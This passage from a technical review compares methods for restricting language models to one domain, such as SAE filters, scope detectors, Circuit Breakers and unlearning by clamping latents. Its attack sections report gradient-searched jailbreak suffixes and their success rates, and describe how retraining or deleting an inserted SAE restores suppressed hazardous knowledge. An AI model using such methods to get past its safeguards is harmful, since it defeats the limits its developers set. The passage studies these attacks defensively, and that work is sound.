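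Even so, in both studies prompts were a weak way to restrict a model, and the model's activations contained a strong signal about what kind of task it had received. This is stronger evidence for scope detectors, including those that use SAE latents, than for filters. A detector needs only one reliable difference between biology and law, but a filter has to remove whatever the later layers would use to answer a legal question.

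### Unfamiliar tasks and close neighbours

The methods above learn from examples of what to reject. Yunis and colleagues tested how much the variety of those examples matters. When the examples covered few kinds of task, Circuit Breakers generally did better than supervised fine-tuning. As the variety grew, fine-tuning caught up and became much stronger. Probes did well throughout, though they sometimes rejected allowed requests.

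The main attraction of a domain filter is that it uses no examples of rejected tasks. Experiments should therefore compare it with the other methods at several levels of variety in those examples. A filter that matched only fine-tuning on one kind of rejected task would still be useful to a developer who had no more varied examples. If it performed much worse than fine-tuning on a varied set, most developers would do better to collect the examples, which Yunis and colleagues think is usually easy.

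Most of Delcourt and colleagues' methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples, while a domain SAE needs millions of tokens of text. They suspected that training SAEs would be too expensive for scoping, and suggested finding a way to control existing ones instead. Their worry may not apply to a filter, since a small SAE for one domain at one layer is much cheaper to train than a large general SAE. An existing general SAE wouldn't work as a filter because it would let through most subjects.

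Developers may also want to exclude tasks very similar to the permitted one. In the extended version of their paper, Yunis and colleagues tested whether methods could allow a single summarisation task, such as summarising news, while rejecting other kinds of summarisation. Most methods succeeded when the training data included those other kinds as examples to reject. When it didn't, only Circuit Breakers (with or without fine-tuning first) and the probe did well. The results were similar for a single sentiment analysis task.

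Training a model to reject only closely related tasks didn't always teach it to reject distant ones. When the only examples to reject were other kinds of summarisation, Circuit Breakers did very badly at rejecting unrelated requests, while DPO did quite well. In the sentiment analysis version, Circuit Breakers was among the best methods. Success with one set of accepted and rejected tasks is therefore weak evidence of success with another, even with the same model and method.

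Closely related tasks and subjects are likely to be harder for a filter to separate than for a detector. News summaries and summaries of other documents probably use many of the same features, so an SAE trained on one would also reconstruct the other. Similarly, a biology filter should have more trouble excluding chemistry or medicine than tax law. Detectors may have the same difficulty. On MMLU, the probe let through more of the "Other" group than of the humanities, and "Other" includes medical subjects, which resemble biology.

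### Breaking the output

Circuit Breakers resembles a filter more closely than the other trained methods do. If r is the model's original activation at a chosen layer and r′ is its activation after training, the method minimises two quantities:

- on allowed requests, ‖r − r′‖²
- on rejected requests, max(0, cos(r, r′))

The first keeps activations where they were. The second pushes them until they are perpendicular to their original direction, which breaks the model's output. In one example, a model limited to sentiment analysis was asked to write a letter to one's younger self, a task it should reject. The prompted model wrote the letter. With Circuit Breakers, the model repeated "words" and "TV" over and over.

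Yunis and colleagues count repetitive output from Circuit Breakers as a rejection. Their detector checks the first 30 characters of a response for words such as "cannot" or "sorry", and for Circuit Breakers it also checks for a pattern that repeats at least four times. The rejection rates for Circuit Breakers therefore include both polite refusals and failed attempts, while the rates for the other trained methods measure refusals or the probe's decisions. The detector matched human judgement on 89 of 90 sample responses and missed one that consisted of jumbled punctuation.

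The same detector would give misleading results for a domain filter. If the filter turned a request for code into a fluent paragraph about cells, or into code that looked right but didn't run, the detector would find neither a refusal nor a repeated pattern and would count the request as accepted. A filter could therefore remove all of a model's programming ability and still score near zero on this detector. Tests of filters should run the code or grade the answer.

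A model that produces broken output may still have the ability. Circuit Breakers adds a LoRA adapter to the model and keeps the original weights. Its effect also depends on the request. On tasks from the rejection examples, it changed activations across the whole prompt, while supervised fine-tuning and DPO changed them only towards the end. On unfamiliar tasks, its changes were much smaller, though still larger than those from the other two methods.

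Developers would have to weigh the method's performance against the effort of tuning it. Results varied sharply with the number of training steps and the choice of layers, and Yunis and colleagues recommend supervised fine-tuning or a probe instead for most purposes. A filter also has settings to tune, including its layer, width and L0, so a fair test should give every method a comparable amount of tuning.

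### Restricting what the model can compute

Rauba and colleagues aim for inability directly. Much of a transformer's computation consists of multiplying a vector by a large matrix of weights, W. They replace chosen matrices with a product of two others, W ≈ BA, and use only the first g terms of the product:

W(g) = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + b_g a_gᵀ

Here b_i is column i of B and a_iᵀ is row i of A. W(g) has rank at most g, so its output contains at most g independent directions. Lowering g removes directions, and raising it to the maximum restores the full model. Simply cutting terms from the original matrices ruins a model long before g is small. Rauba and colleagues therefore continue training at full rank and at randomly chosen lower ranks, so the model learns to work with fewer directions.

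A filter similarly limits the output of its layer. However, the subject experiments by Rauba and colleagues restrict matrices only in the feedforward parts of the model, so attention and the residual stream can still carry information past the restricted matrices. A filter on the whole stream would prevent this.

Fewer directions don't necessarily mean less ability. Rauba and colleagues trained three small models on artificial true-or-false tasks, such as deciding whether a string of brackets balances. All the models scored 99% or more at full rank. With only 6% of the maximum rank, accuracy was as follows:

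| Model | Balanced brackets | Comparing lengths | Finding a substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Pythia-1B | 87% | 96% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 92% | 71% | 78% |

Llama's performance barely dropped. The other two models got much worse at some tasks and only slightly worse at others, and within each task their performance dropped most on the hardest examples. This happened even though nothing targeted a particular task. A restriction can therefore look selective just because some tasks are more fragile than others, and a test of a filter has to rule this out.

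Rauba and colleagues tried to remove chosen subjects from Qwen2.5-0.5B after general training on about a billion tokens. They first reduced the rank of one matrix at a time and measured accuracy on five MMLU subjects (biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics). Most reductions had no significant effect, but a few lowered the score in particular subjects. They then searched for combinations of up to nine reductions. The search objective rewarded accuracy on the subjects to keep and penalised accuracy on the subjects to suppress, with a heavy added penalty if accuracy on any subject to keep fell by more than one percentage point.

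The search found one combination that suppressed chemistry and another that suppressed both chemistry and biology. Rauba and colleagues report no degradation on the other subjects in their main discussion, but elsewhere say only that collateral damage was limited. This is evidence that a restriction can suppress one science without suppressing closely related ones. However, the search appears to have chosen its combinations by their scores on the same questions used to report the results, which would make the restriction look more selective than it is. The subjects to keep were all scientific or mathematical, so the effect on other abilities is unclear.

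This procedure also differs from passive scoping, because it needs a list of subjects to suppress. A developer could reverse the objective to keep only biology, but the search would still reduce only the unwanted abilities it had tests for. A filter trained only on biology avoids this limitation, if it works.

The same study has the clearest test of whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Rauba and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on the bracket task and prompted it to refuse and write a poem about the moon instead. They then trained a linear probe to read the correct answer from the final layer's activations. At ranks of 512 and above, the model's accuracy fell to roughly chance, but the probe recovered the correct answer almost as often as the model gave it under a normal prompt, so the model was still computing the answer.

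At ranks of 64 and below, both the model's accuracy under the normal prompt and the probe's accuracy collapsed. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the low rank had removed the ability itself. This seems likely for the bracket task, although a linear probe at one layer can miss information that the model encodes in another form. The result doesn't show that the milder, targeted reductions removed chemistry knowledge, because this restriction was severe enough to ruin the bracket task and Rauba and colleagues didn't run the probe on chemistry.

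They warn that suppressed abilities might return under adaptive prompting or further training, and that there is no reason to expect a particular rank to correspond to a particular ability. They also test systems that choose the rank for each request. One starts at the lowest rank and raises it whenever the model is uncertain about its answer. This saves computation on easy questions, but it would be a poor way to scope a model. An out-of-domain request might well make a restricted model uncertain, and the system would then raise the rank and restore more of the model's abilities.

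Delcourt and colleagues describe another possible way to limit a model's abilities. Some models route each token through only part of their weights, and a developer could fix that routing after the system prompt so that a user's later requests couldn't reach other parts of the network. They had begun exploring the idea but didn't yet know whether it would work. They expected it to limit what the model could do without making it refuse, so, as with a domain filter, a developer would need another method to produce refusals.

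### What a convincing filter test needs

Suppose inserting a biology filter lowers a model's accuracy from 65% to 40% on law but only from 70% to 64% on biology. The filter may have restricted the model to biology, but several less interesting explanations would also fit these numbers.

A restricted model may perform worse because any SAE of this size damages it. A researcher can test this by training a general SAE with the same width, L0, sparsity rule, layer and number of training tokens, and inserting it in the same way. Existing SAEs often don't allow this comparison. In *domain specific saes*, for instance, the general SAE is eight times as wide as the domain SAE trained from scratch. If the domain SAE were worse on law, its smaller dictionary could be the reason.

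Another explanation is that law questions are more fragile than biology questions. To test this, the researcher can damage the activations in a way that has nothing to do with subject matter. A simple version adds noise:

x′ = x + σ‖x‖u

where u is a random direction of length 1 and σ controls the amount. The researcher increases σ until the loss on biology text equals the loss with the filter in place, then uses the same σ on law. If the noise hurts law as much as the filter does, the filter's apparent selectivity comes from the test. This control matters because a change aimed at one behaviour can do general harm, as *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found with refusal.

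Random noise may be too unlike an SAE's errors, which tend to follow particular directions. A second matched control could use the general SAE with a lower L0, chosen to do the same damage on biology. PCA is also worth testing, with the number of directions chosen the same way. If PCA restricts the model equally well, the developer doesn't need an SAE.

These invented scores show how the controls might change the conclusion:

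| What the model receives | Biology | Chemistry | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| Biology filter | 64% | 50% | 40% |
| General SAE, same width and L0 | 61% | 57% | 56% |
| Noise with the same damage on biology | 64% | 53% | 52% |

Matched noise accounts for 13 of the 25 points that the model loses on law. The remaining 12 are reasonable evidence that the filter restricts by subject. On chemistry, the model scores only 3 points lower with the filter than with the noise, which could easily be chance in a small test. The filtered model also keeps 38% of its above-chance score on law, so the filter weakens its ability in law but doesn't remove it.

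A test of a model restricted to biology needs domains both close to biology and distant from it. Testing only law would overstate how precisely the filter follows the boundary of biology. Testing only chemistry would probably understate the filter's value to a company whose main worry is that users will ask for code. The test should include easy and hard tasks in each domain, because a restriction may remove only the model's ability to do the hard ones.

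To control for differences in difficulty, one can train a second filter on law with the same settings and test both filters on both subjects. If each filter does more harm to the other subject than to its own, the difference can't be explained by one subject's tasks being more fragile. Kissane and colleagues used this design to compare the reconstructions of their chat and Pile SAEs, and it would work equally well for accuracy.

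The researcher should also use tests that bring out as much of the model's remaining ability as possible. Multiple-choice questions can reveal partial knowledge that the model can't turn into a full answer, while written answers and programs show whether the remaining ability is useful. Worked examples in the prompt and several attempts at each question may bring out more. If the system also has a scope detector, the researcher should switch it off for these tests, because its refusals would hide what the filter lets through.

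## Experiments under attack and retraining

A restriction that holds in ordinary tests may fail when someone tries to undo it. An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Someone who uses it through a website or an API controls only the prompt. If the provider also offers fine-tuning, a customer can retrain the model without seeing its weights. Anyone who can download the weights can change every part of the system, including the SAE.

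Hernandez tested domain filters for safety, while the more detailed attack experiments use general SAEs. Those experiments show how well SAE-based restrictions resist attack, but they do not establish whether a biology filter would stop a determined user from getting working code.

### Inserting a general SAE as a defence

Saiyed and colleagues inserted a pretrained SAE at an intermediate layer of each of six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. They used a seventh model, Qwen2.5-7B, mainly to study the choice of layer. They discarded the reconstruction error, as a domain filter does.

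In the main attack, a program searches for a short string of tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. It follows the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the chance of a compliant answer. The SAE doesn't block gradients, so the attacker can also run the search with the SAE in place. The table shows the share of about 218 harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The "old attack" uses strings found on the original model, and the "new attack" uses strings found with the SAE in place.

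| Model | Plain request, original | Plain request, with SAE | Old attack, original | Old attack, with SAE | New attack, with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 13.8% | 8.3% | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 29.6% | 1.8% | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 52.8% | 33.5% | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 8B | 18.8% | 26.1% | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 70B | 21.6% | 10.1% | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
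| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 16.1% | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

Saiyed and colleagues report that the median success rate fell from 55% to 19% when the attacker searched on the same version of the model they then attacked, although the table lists 53% and 20%. With a second attack, which doesn't use gradients, the median fell from 19% to 10%. Their headline figure is a reduction of up to fivefold, but the reductions in the table range from less than twofold to about eightfold.

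On the Gemma models, the SAE gave less protection once the attacker took it into account. On Gemma 9B, for example, the old attack succeeded 9% of the time and the new one 38%. On the Llama models, the new attack did worse than the old one, and even worse than the plain request. More effective strings existed, because the search on the original model had found some. The SAE probably made the search harder without removing all the weaknesses, so a better search might succeed more often than this one did.

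Saiyed and colleagues also tripled the length of the search, using 50 requests. Strings found on the original model did no better than before against models with the SAE: their success rate fell from 10% to 4% on Gemma 9B and stayed at 34% on Llama 8B. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that a longer search doesn't easily overcome the SAE. But this search ignored the SAE, so the extra steps may only have fitted the strings more closely to the original model. Strings found with the SAE in place did improve with more steps, at least when tested on the original Llama 8B, where their success rate rose from 24% to 64%. The shorter search had evidently ended well before these strings stopped improving.

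Results for 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts depended on how the researchers identified harmful answers. One classifier found harmful content in 23% of answers from the original models and 16% from the models with SAEs. A second found it in 45% and 41%. A check for refusals counted about 96% of prompts as successful for the original models and 97% with SAEs, so the SAEs didn't make the models refuse more often. The confidence intervals for the first classifier overlap, so the fall it measured may not be real. If it is, it may be partly because the answers became less useful.

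### The effects of L0, layer and general damage

A lower L0 gave more protection. At layer 20 of Gemma 9B, the old attack succeeded 0.9% of the time with an L0 of 11, 14.4% with an L0 of 68 and 21.2% with an L0 of 310. On Llama 8B, the success rate rose from 0.5% with 32 or 64 active latents to 2.3% with 128 or 256.

In Gemma and Qwen, the SAE gave much less protection when inserted late in the model. In Gemma 9B, the old attack succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. In Qwen, it never succeeded with an SAE at layer 7, but it succeeded 59.6% of the time with one at layer 23, about as often as without an SAE. This is consistent with a late filter acting after the model has done most of its computation.

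The choice of SAE can matter as much as the choice of layer, so a developer can't assume that two SAEs at the same layer are equally robust. At layer 19 of Llama 8B, the old attack succeeded 22.5% of the time with the SAE in the main experiment and 0.5% of the time with SAEs from another collection.

Saiyed and colleagues recommend intermediate layers as a compromise between robustness and normal behaviour. They judge normal behaviour mainly by harmful answers to plain requests, so a model that produced only nonsense would score perfectly. Chen and colleagues' MMLU tests showed that general SAEs can considerably reduce performance. An L0 of 11 probably reduces it more than an L0 of 68, so some of the extra protection may come from the model being less capable. To test this, researchers would need to compare attack success between models with equal scores on ordinary tasks.

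### Is the SAE a bottleneck?

Saiyed and colleagues attribute their results to a representational bottleneck. They argue that attack strings rely on a shared set of features, and that the SAE leaves the search fewer directions in which to improve a string.

Part of the evidence is the overlap between the most active latents for different strings, measured as the number of latents two strings share divided by the number active in either. The overlap averaged 0.36 for pairs of attack strings, 0.33 for pairs of random texts, and 0.09 for an attack string paired with random text. Attack strings therefore share few of their most active latents with random text, but they are hardly more alike than random texts are, which is weak evidence for a special set of attack features.

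The gradients give mixed support for the bottleneck explanation. With the SAE in place, successive gradients on Llama 8B pointed in more similar directions (cosine similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.80), and the search ended with a higher loss. The same happened on Gemma 9B. This is good evidence that the search stagnates. A bottleneck should also reduce the effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the gradients spread. It fell from 1.88 to 1.72 on Llama but barely changed on Gemma (from 1.85 to 1.84), even though Gemma was the model on which the old attack lost most of its effectiveness.

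A simpler explanation is that almost any disturbance breaks these strings because they depend on fine details of the original activations. Saiyed and colleagues cite a defence that adds random noise to a model's input vectors, with no sparse bottleneck, and that cut the main attack's success rate on another model from 94% to 0%. A matched-noise control, as in a filter test, would help distinguish the two explanations.

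A domain filter might break such strings more thoroughly, since they look nothing like textbook biology. But this would offer little protection against a user who wants code and looks for ordinary wording that the filter passes.

### Switching off latents for unwanted knowledge

Unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. Researchers can do this with an SAE by suppressing the latents linked to that knowledge, which is the reverse of a domain filter's approach.

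Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. They used biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They selected latents that were often active on hazardous biology text but rarely on Wikipedia.

Setting a latent to zero was ineffective. In one case, the researchers zeroed a latent for natural selection and adaptation while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. It switched to a wrong answer, with equal confidence, only when they clamped the latent to (fixed it at) about −20. A negative value pushes the activation away from the concept.

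A domain filter leaves out the directions missing from its dictionary, which resembles setting latents to zero. A model can apparently often still reach an answer from the directions that remain, so a filter probably has to leave out many related features before an ability disappears.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the clamped directions mattered. Whenever a selected latent became active, they clamped a randomly chosen latent in its place. On Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more general damage. On the older Gemma 2B, it worked just as well, so the selected latents there may have mainly detected biology and triggered a disruption.

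Clamping 10 to 20 latents removed a substantial part of the tested knowledge, but it had larger side effects on unrelated questions than Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces activations in a random direction. Later researchers tried to reduce these side effects by clamping less often.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, raised the level a latent must reach before clamping begins. On Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 58.6% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on four unrelated MMLU subjects fell from 57.1% to 55.2%. A second version, which clamps a latent associated with refusal when any selected latent is strongly active, lowered accuracy to 27.2% on WMDP and 53.5% on MMLU. RMU reduced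 WMDP accuracy slightly less, to 31.5%, but caused no loss on MMLU.

Khoriaty and colleagues ran a small attack test that was inconclusive. They searched for an added string that would make the model answer one hazardous question again, but both RMU and the refusal version kept producing gibberish. They concluded that their attack was too weak or unsuitable, because other researchers had broken established unlearning methods with enough computation.

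Dynamic SAE Guardrails, which Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, first decides whether the whole prompt is about the unwanted subject. It computes

ρ = (tokens with at least one selected latent active) / (all tokens).

If ρ exceeds a threshold, the method clamps all the selected latents at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. The usual threshold is the 95th percentile of ρ on ordinary text, so about 5% of ordinary passages should trigger clamping.

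Muhamed and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on questions that the original model answered correctly in every ordering of the options. Their method reduced accuracy on hazardous biology from 100% to 29.6%, while RMU reduced it to 50.0% and the method of Farrell and colleagues to 59.2%. All three kept at least 99% of the original accuracy on selected MMLU questions. When Muhamed and colleagues clamped their latents without first checking the prompt, strong clamping also reduced MMLU accuracy. Much of the improvement therefore comes from checking the prompt to decide when to clamp.

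Experiments with image generators support the same conclusion. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that SAEs located unwanted objects reliably, but that changing the latents often produced abnormal activations and badly distorted images. The paper got cleaner results by using the SAE only to find the affected regions, then replacing their activations with ones from regions without the object.

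Changing latents can still work better than changing raw activations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* introduces CC-Delta, which shifts selected latents to counter the effect of a jailbreak. Across four models, it gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than a similar shift of the raw activations, including against unfamiliar jailbreaks and one that adapts to the model's answers. Its main drawback was that models followed instructions less well. But CC-Delta isn't a filter, because it adds the reconstruction error back. Its whole effect is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the original activation.

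### Restoring an ability by fine-tuning

Muhamed and colleagues also simulated a customer who can fine-tune a model through an API. They trained several versions of the model on the WMDP biology test questions for ten epochs (passes over the data). The RMU model recovered quickly and eventually did better than the original model given the same training. Accuracy rose slowly when they fine-tuned the original model and added the guardrail only afterward.

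When the guardrail was also active during fine-tuning, accuracy stayed near chance for about seven epochs before recovering, but general ability declined somewhat. When RMU was combined with a guardrail added after training, accuracy stayed near 25% throughout. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the guardrail's resistance to the fact that activations changed little during fine-tuning, so the selected latents still responded to hazardous questions.

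This is a severe test because training on the test questions can teach a model answers it never knew. Still, the results suggest that an inserted SAE can slow retraining but not prevent it indefinitely. The provider of a filtered biology tutor would therefore need to repeat the out-of-domain tests after each round of fine-tuning.

A detector can appear even more robust. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE latents to detect unwanted knowledge while a model writes, and replaces the response with "I don't know". With this method, two small models scored 0% on WMDP cybersecurity questions, and never more than 0.25% after 64 attempts per question, reworded prompts or further fine-tuning.

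The detector was active during all these attacks, so the results show that it kept identifying the questions, not that the model had lost the knowledge. The two models also had little knowledge to recover, since they originally scored only about 33% and 32%, not far above guessing.

### When the user holds the weights

An inserted SAE is a separate step in the program that runs the model, so a user who has the weights can delete it with a small code change. This restores the full model without any training. Khoriaty and colleagues call this removal trivial and conclude that SAE clamping requires closed weights. Farrell and colleagues also acknowledge that the knowledge remains in the weights, but think the method could still be useful for models available only through an API.

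The same applies to a domain filter, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that this is probably true even if the developer has adapted the later layers to the filter. An attacker who can compute gradients through an SAE could usually also remove it, so the gradient attacks by Saiyed and colleagues are mainly useful as a demanding test for hosted models.

Changing the weights removes this shortcut. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses general SAEs to find latents that activate on hazardous text. It then fine-tunes the model with LoRA so that they no longer do, while keeping the model's activations on harmless text close to the original. The finished model doesn't need the SAE. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. The model's fluency score on related topics also fell,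 from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2.

An attacker would have to retrain or edit the new weights to recover the original ability, unless the original model is also available. If the developer releases the LoRA matrices separately, the attacker can leave them out. Retraining needs some data and computation, but perhaps not much. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which supposedly forgotten knowledge returned after light fine-tuning, and Farrell and colleagues cite one that removed a single direction from the activations and recovered much of what RMU had suppressed. Ashuach and colleagues leave open how well their own method resists such attacks.

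A developer who has to release the weights could try to build a domain filter's effect into them, for example by training a copy of the model, without an SAE, to imitate the filtered model on both biology and other text, then releasing only the copy. An attacker could no longer recover the full model by deleting the SAE. But this training would need a broad sample of out-of-domain text, which the filter does not need. The copy might also imitate the filtered model's failures while keeping much of the underlying ability.

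## Experiments on detecting out-of-domain inputs

A biology tutor with only a filter cannot decline a request for code, and its answer may be garbled, or fluent but wrong. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a fluent but wrong answer from MetaMath-7B, a language model fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, the model calculated that 30 out of 50 states is 60%, took 60% of 50, and answered 30.

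A scope detector can prevent such answers by having the system refuse the request or reroute it to another model. Rerouting makes the detector's mistakes less harmful, because a biology question that the detector misjudges still gets an answer. But if the other model is unrestricted, users can use the abilities that the developer wanted to withhold.

### Reconstruction error as a score

The simplest score for a filtered model is the filter's own reconstruction error. For a request of T tokens, it could be

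score = (1/T) × sum over tokens of ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖².

The developer computes this score for a few thousand held-out biology requests and picks a threshold. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of those scores, the system will refuse about 5% of similar biology requests. Setting the threshold this way requires no out-of-domain examples, but without them the developer can't tell how many out-of-domain requests will score below it.

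The score fails when the SAE reconstructs unfamiliar activations well. Bouman and Heskes produced an extreme case with an autoencoder for images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They constructed an image that looked like none of these digits but had a reconstruction error of only 0.014. The lowest error on any normal image was 8.47, so any threshold that accepted a normal image would also accept the constructed one. The problem depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and it sometimes came and went during training. A developer who retrains a domain SAE should therefore test the detector again. Bouman and Heskes recommend deliberately searching for such inputs.

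Ordinary out-of-domain requests can also go undetected. The fully fine-tuned chemistry SAE described earlier still explained 44.8% of the variance in general text, and some of that text probably had reconstruction errors as low as those of difficult chemistry passages.

Reconstruction error also ignores which latents the SAE used. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, add this information in what they call an energy score:

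energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + sum over i of f_i · log((1 − p_i) / p_i).

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, f_i is the value of latent i, and p_i is how often that latent was active in training. A latent that was active 1% of the time has a weight of log 99, or about 4.6, and one that was active half the time has a weight of zero. A tax question that a biology SAE reconstructs well could still get a high score if the reconstruction uses rare latents.

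Suresh and colleagues tested the score on a language model with 25 million parameters. They trained both the model and its SAEs only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They added typos to some words in the stories and measured how well different scores separated the altered stories from clean ones. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
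|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the training average, allowing for how much activations normally vary in each direction. Entropy measures uncertainty. The energy score did best, though its lead over Mahalanobis distance was small.

A threshold of two standard deviations above the average for clean stories accepted 97.7% of clean stories and rejected 99.8% of those with typos in 80% of their words. At three standard deviations, the figures were 99.8% and 88.6%. Suresh and colleagues note that the best threshold depends on the kind and degree of unfamiliarity, which a developer won't know in advance. The score also varied with style, averaging 528 on the training stories, 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare.

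These SAEs resemble domain SAEs, but the test was probably easier than scoping a general model. The language model was trained only on stories, so Shakespeare was outside the training data of both the model and its SAEs. A general model has already been trained on plenty of out-of-domain text, such as tax law.

A biology tutor also shouldn't refuse a question because it contains typos. In Llama 3.1 8B with a general SAE, putting typos in 75% of the words of exam questions activated up to 10% more latents. A detector that counts unusual latents might therefore reject questions from students who spell badly. The held-out requests used to set the threshold should include misspelled ones.

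### Following latents from layer to layer

Shaheen and Mendelson use pretrained general SAEs, so their detector doesn't require training a domain SAE. Their paper appeared at the ICML machine learning conference under the title *Domain Restriction via SAE Multi-Layer Transitions*. They tested Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using an SAE with about 16,000 latents at each layer. The method has seven steps:

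1. Run the text through the language model and record the residual stream after each layer.
2. Pass every token's activation through the encoder of that layer's SAE.
3. Average each latent over all the tokens, which leaves one list of latents per layer.
4. Remove latents that are active very often on general text, since they say little about the domain.
5. Keep the 10 strongest remaining latents at each layer, and record only which ones they are.
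6. On in-domain examples, count how often each latent at one layer occurs with each latent at the next, and convert the counts to probabilities.
7. Score a new request by how improbable its pairs of latents are.

One set of experiments used a cut-off of 0.1 in the fourth step. If this is a fraction, it matches Sun and colleagues' definition of dense latents.

The probability in the sixth step is

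p(j given i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD).

C(i, j) is the number of in-domain examples in which latent i is among the top 10 at one layer and latent j is among the top 10 at the next. N(i) is the sum of C(i, j) over all j, D is the number of latents, and α is a small constant that prevents zero probabilities. The anomaly score is the average of −log p(j given i) over the 100 pairs of top-10 latents from each two neighbouring layers, then over all layers.

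Suppose a latent for cell division is in the top 10 for 100 biology examples, so N is 1,000, and a latent for DNA follows it in 80 of them. With α = 1 and D = 16,384, the probability is 81/17,384, and the pair scores 5.4. A pair that never occurred has a probability of 1/17,384 and scores 9.8. If the first latent never appeared in the biology examples, the pair scores 9.7. The score therefore penalises new combinations of familiar latents about as heavily as unfamiliar latents.

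A "transition" here means only that two latents are strong in the same text at neighbouring layers, not that one causes the other. Averaging over tokens also means that a long biology passage ending with a short request for code might still get a normal score.

Shaheen and Mendelson used a cruder score to test whether transitions between layers carry more information than single layers. They listed every latent, or sequence of latents across neighbouring layers, that occurred in the in-domain examples, then checked how many of a new text's latents or sequences were on the list. Over 12 pairs of in-domain and out-of-domain data, the mean AUROC was 0.84 for single layers, 0.92 for one-step transitions and 0.91 for two-step transitions.

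The probability score was also about as good as two more complex methods for modelling sequences. On news articles, its mean AUROC was 0.919, compared with 0.912 and 0.910 for the other two.

### Comparison with a likelihood ratio

Shaheen and Mendelson compare their detector with the method of Zhang and colleagues, which needs two versions of a language model, the original and one fine-tuned on the domain. It calculates

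S(x) = p_original(x) / p_fine-tuned(x),

where p is the probability that a model assigns to the whole text. Fine-tuning on biology should make biology text more probable and leave most other text less affected, so a high ratio suggests that the text is out of domain.

The probability from one model isn't enough to detect out-of-domain inputs. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, it had an AUROC of 0.008, so it ranked nearly every pair of in-domain and out-of-domain texts in the wrong order. The ratio of two models' probabilities had an AUROC of 1.000. The out-of-domain texts in that test were short film reviews, and short texts tend to have higher total probabilities.

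The next table gives the AUROC for the SAE detector, using the probability score, and for the likelihood ratio. In the first four rows, the in-domain text comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups, and the out-of-domain text comes from other datasets. In the last four rows, the in-domain and out-of-domain texts come from the same dataset but differ in subject or purpose.

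| Test | SAE detector, 2B | SAE detector, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups vs SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 20 Newsgroups vs MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 20 Newsgroups vs RTE (sentence pairs) | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 20 Newsgroups vs IMDB (film reviews) | 0.917 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
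| AG News, mean of four subjects | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ROSTD (assistant requests) | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS (assistant requests) | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.849 |

The likelihood ratio is almost perfect when the datasets differ, and the SAE detector is clearly worse. The gap is wider at a fixed threshold. On IMDB, the SAE detector with the 2B model had a false positive rate of 62% at a true positive rate of 95%, compared with less than 1% for the likelihood ratio. These tests also provide little evidence about how well the methods detect differences in subject matter, because newsgroup posts also differ from film reviews in length and format.

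AG News is closer to what a biology tutor needs. Its articles cover world news, sport, business, and science and technology, and the experiments treat each subject in turn as the domain. The SAE detector performed much better than the likelihood ratio on this dataset. On ROSTD and SNIPS, the two methods performed similarly with the 2B model, but with the 9B model the likelihood ratio was better on SNIPS.

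Another drawback of the likelihood ratio for a tutor is that short questions often contain too little information for it to work, as Zhang and colleagues found. They had the fine-tuned model write an answer first, then scored the question and answer together. This improved detection for some kinds of short question, but the system has to generate an answer before it can refuse the question.

### Domains that are too finely divided

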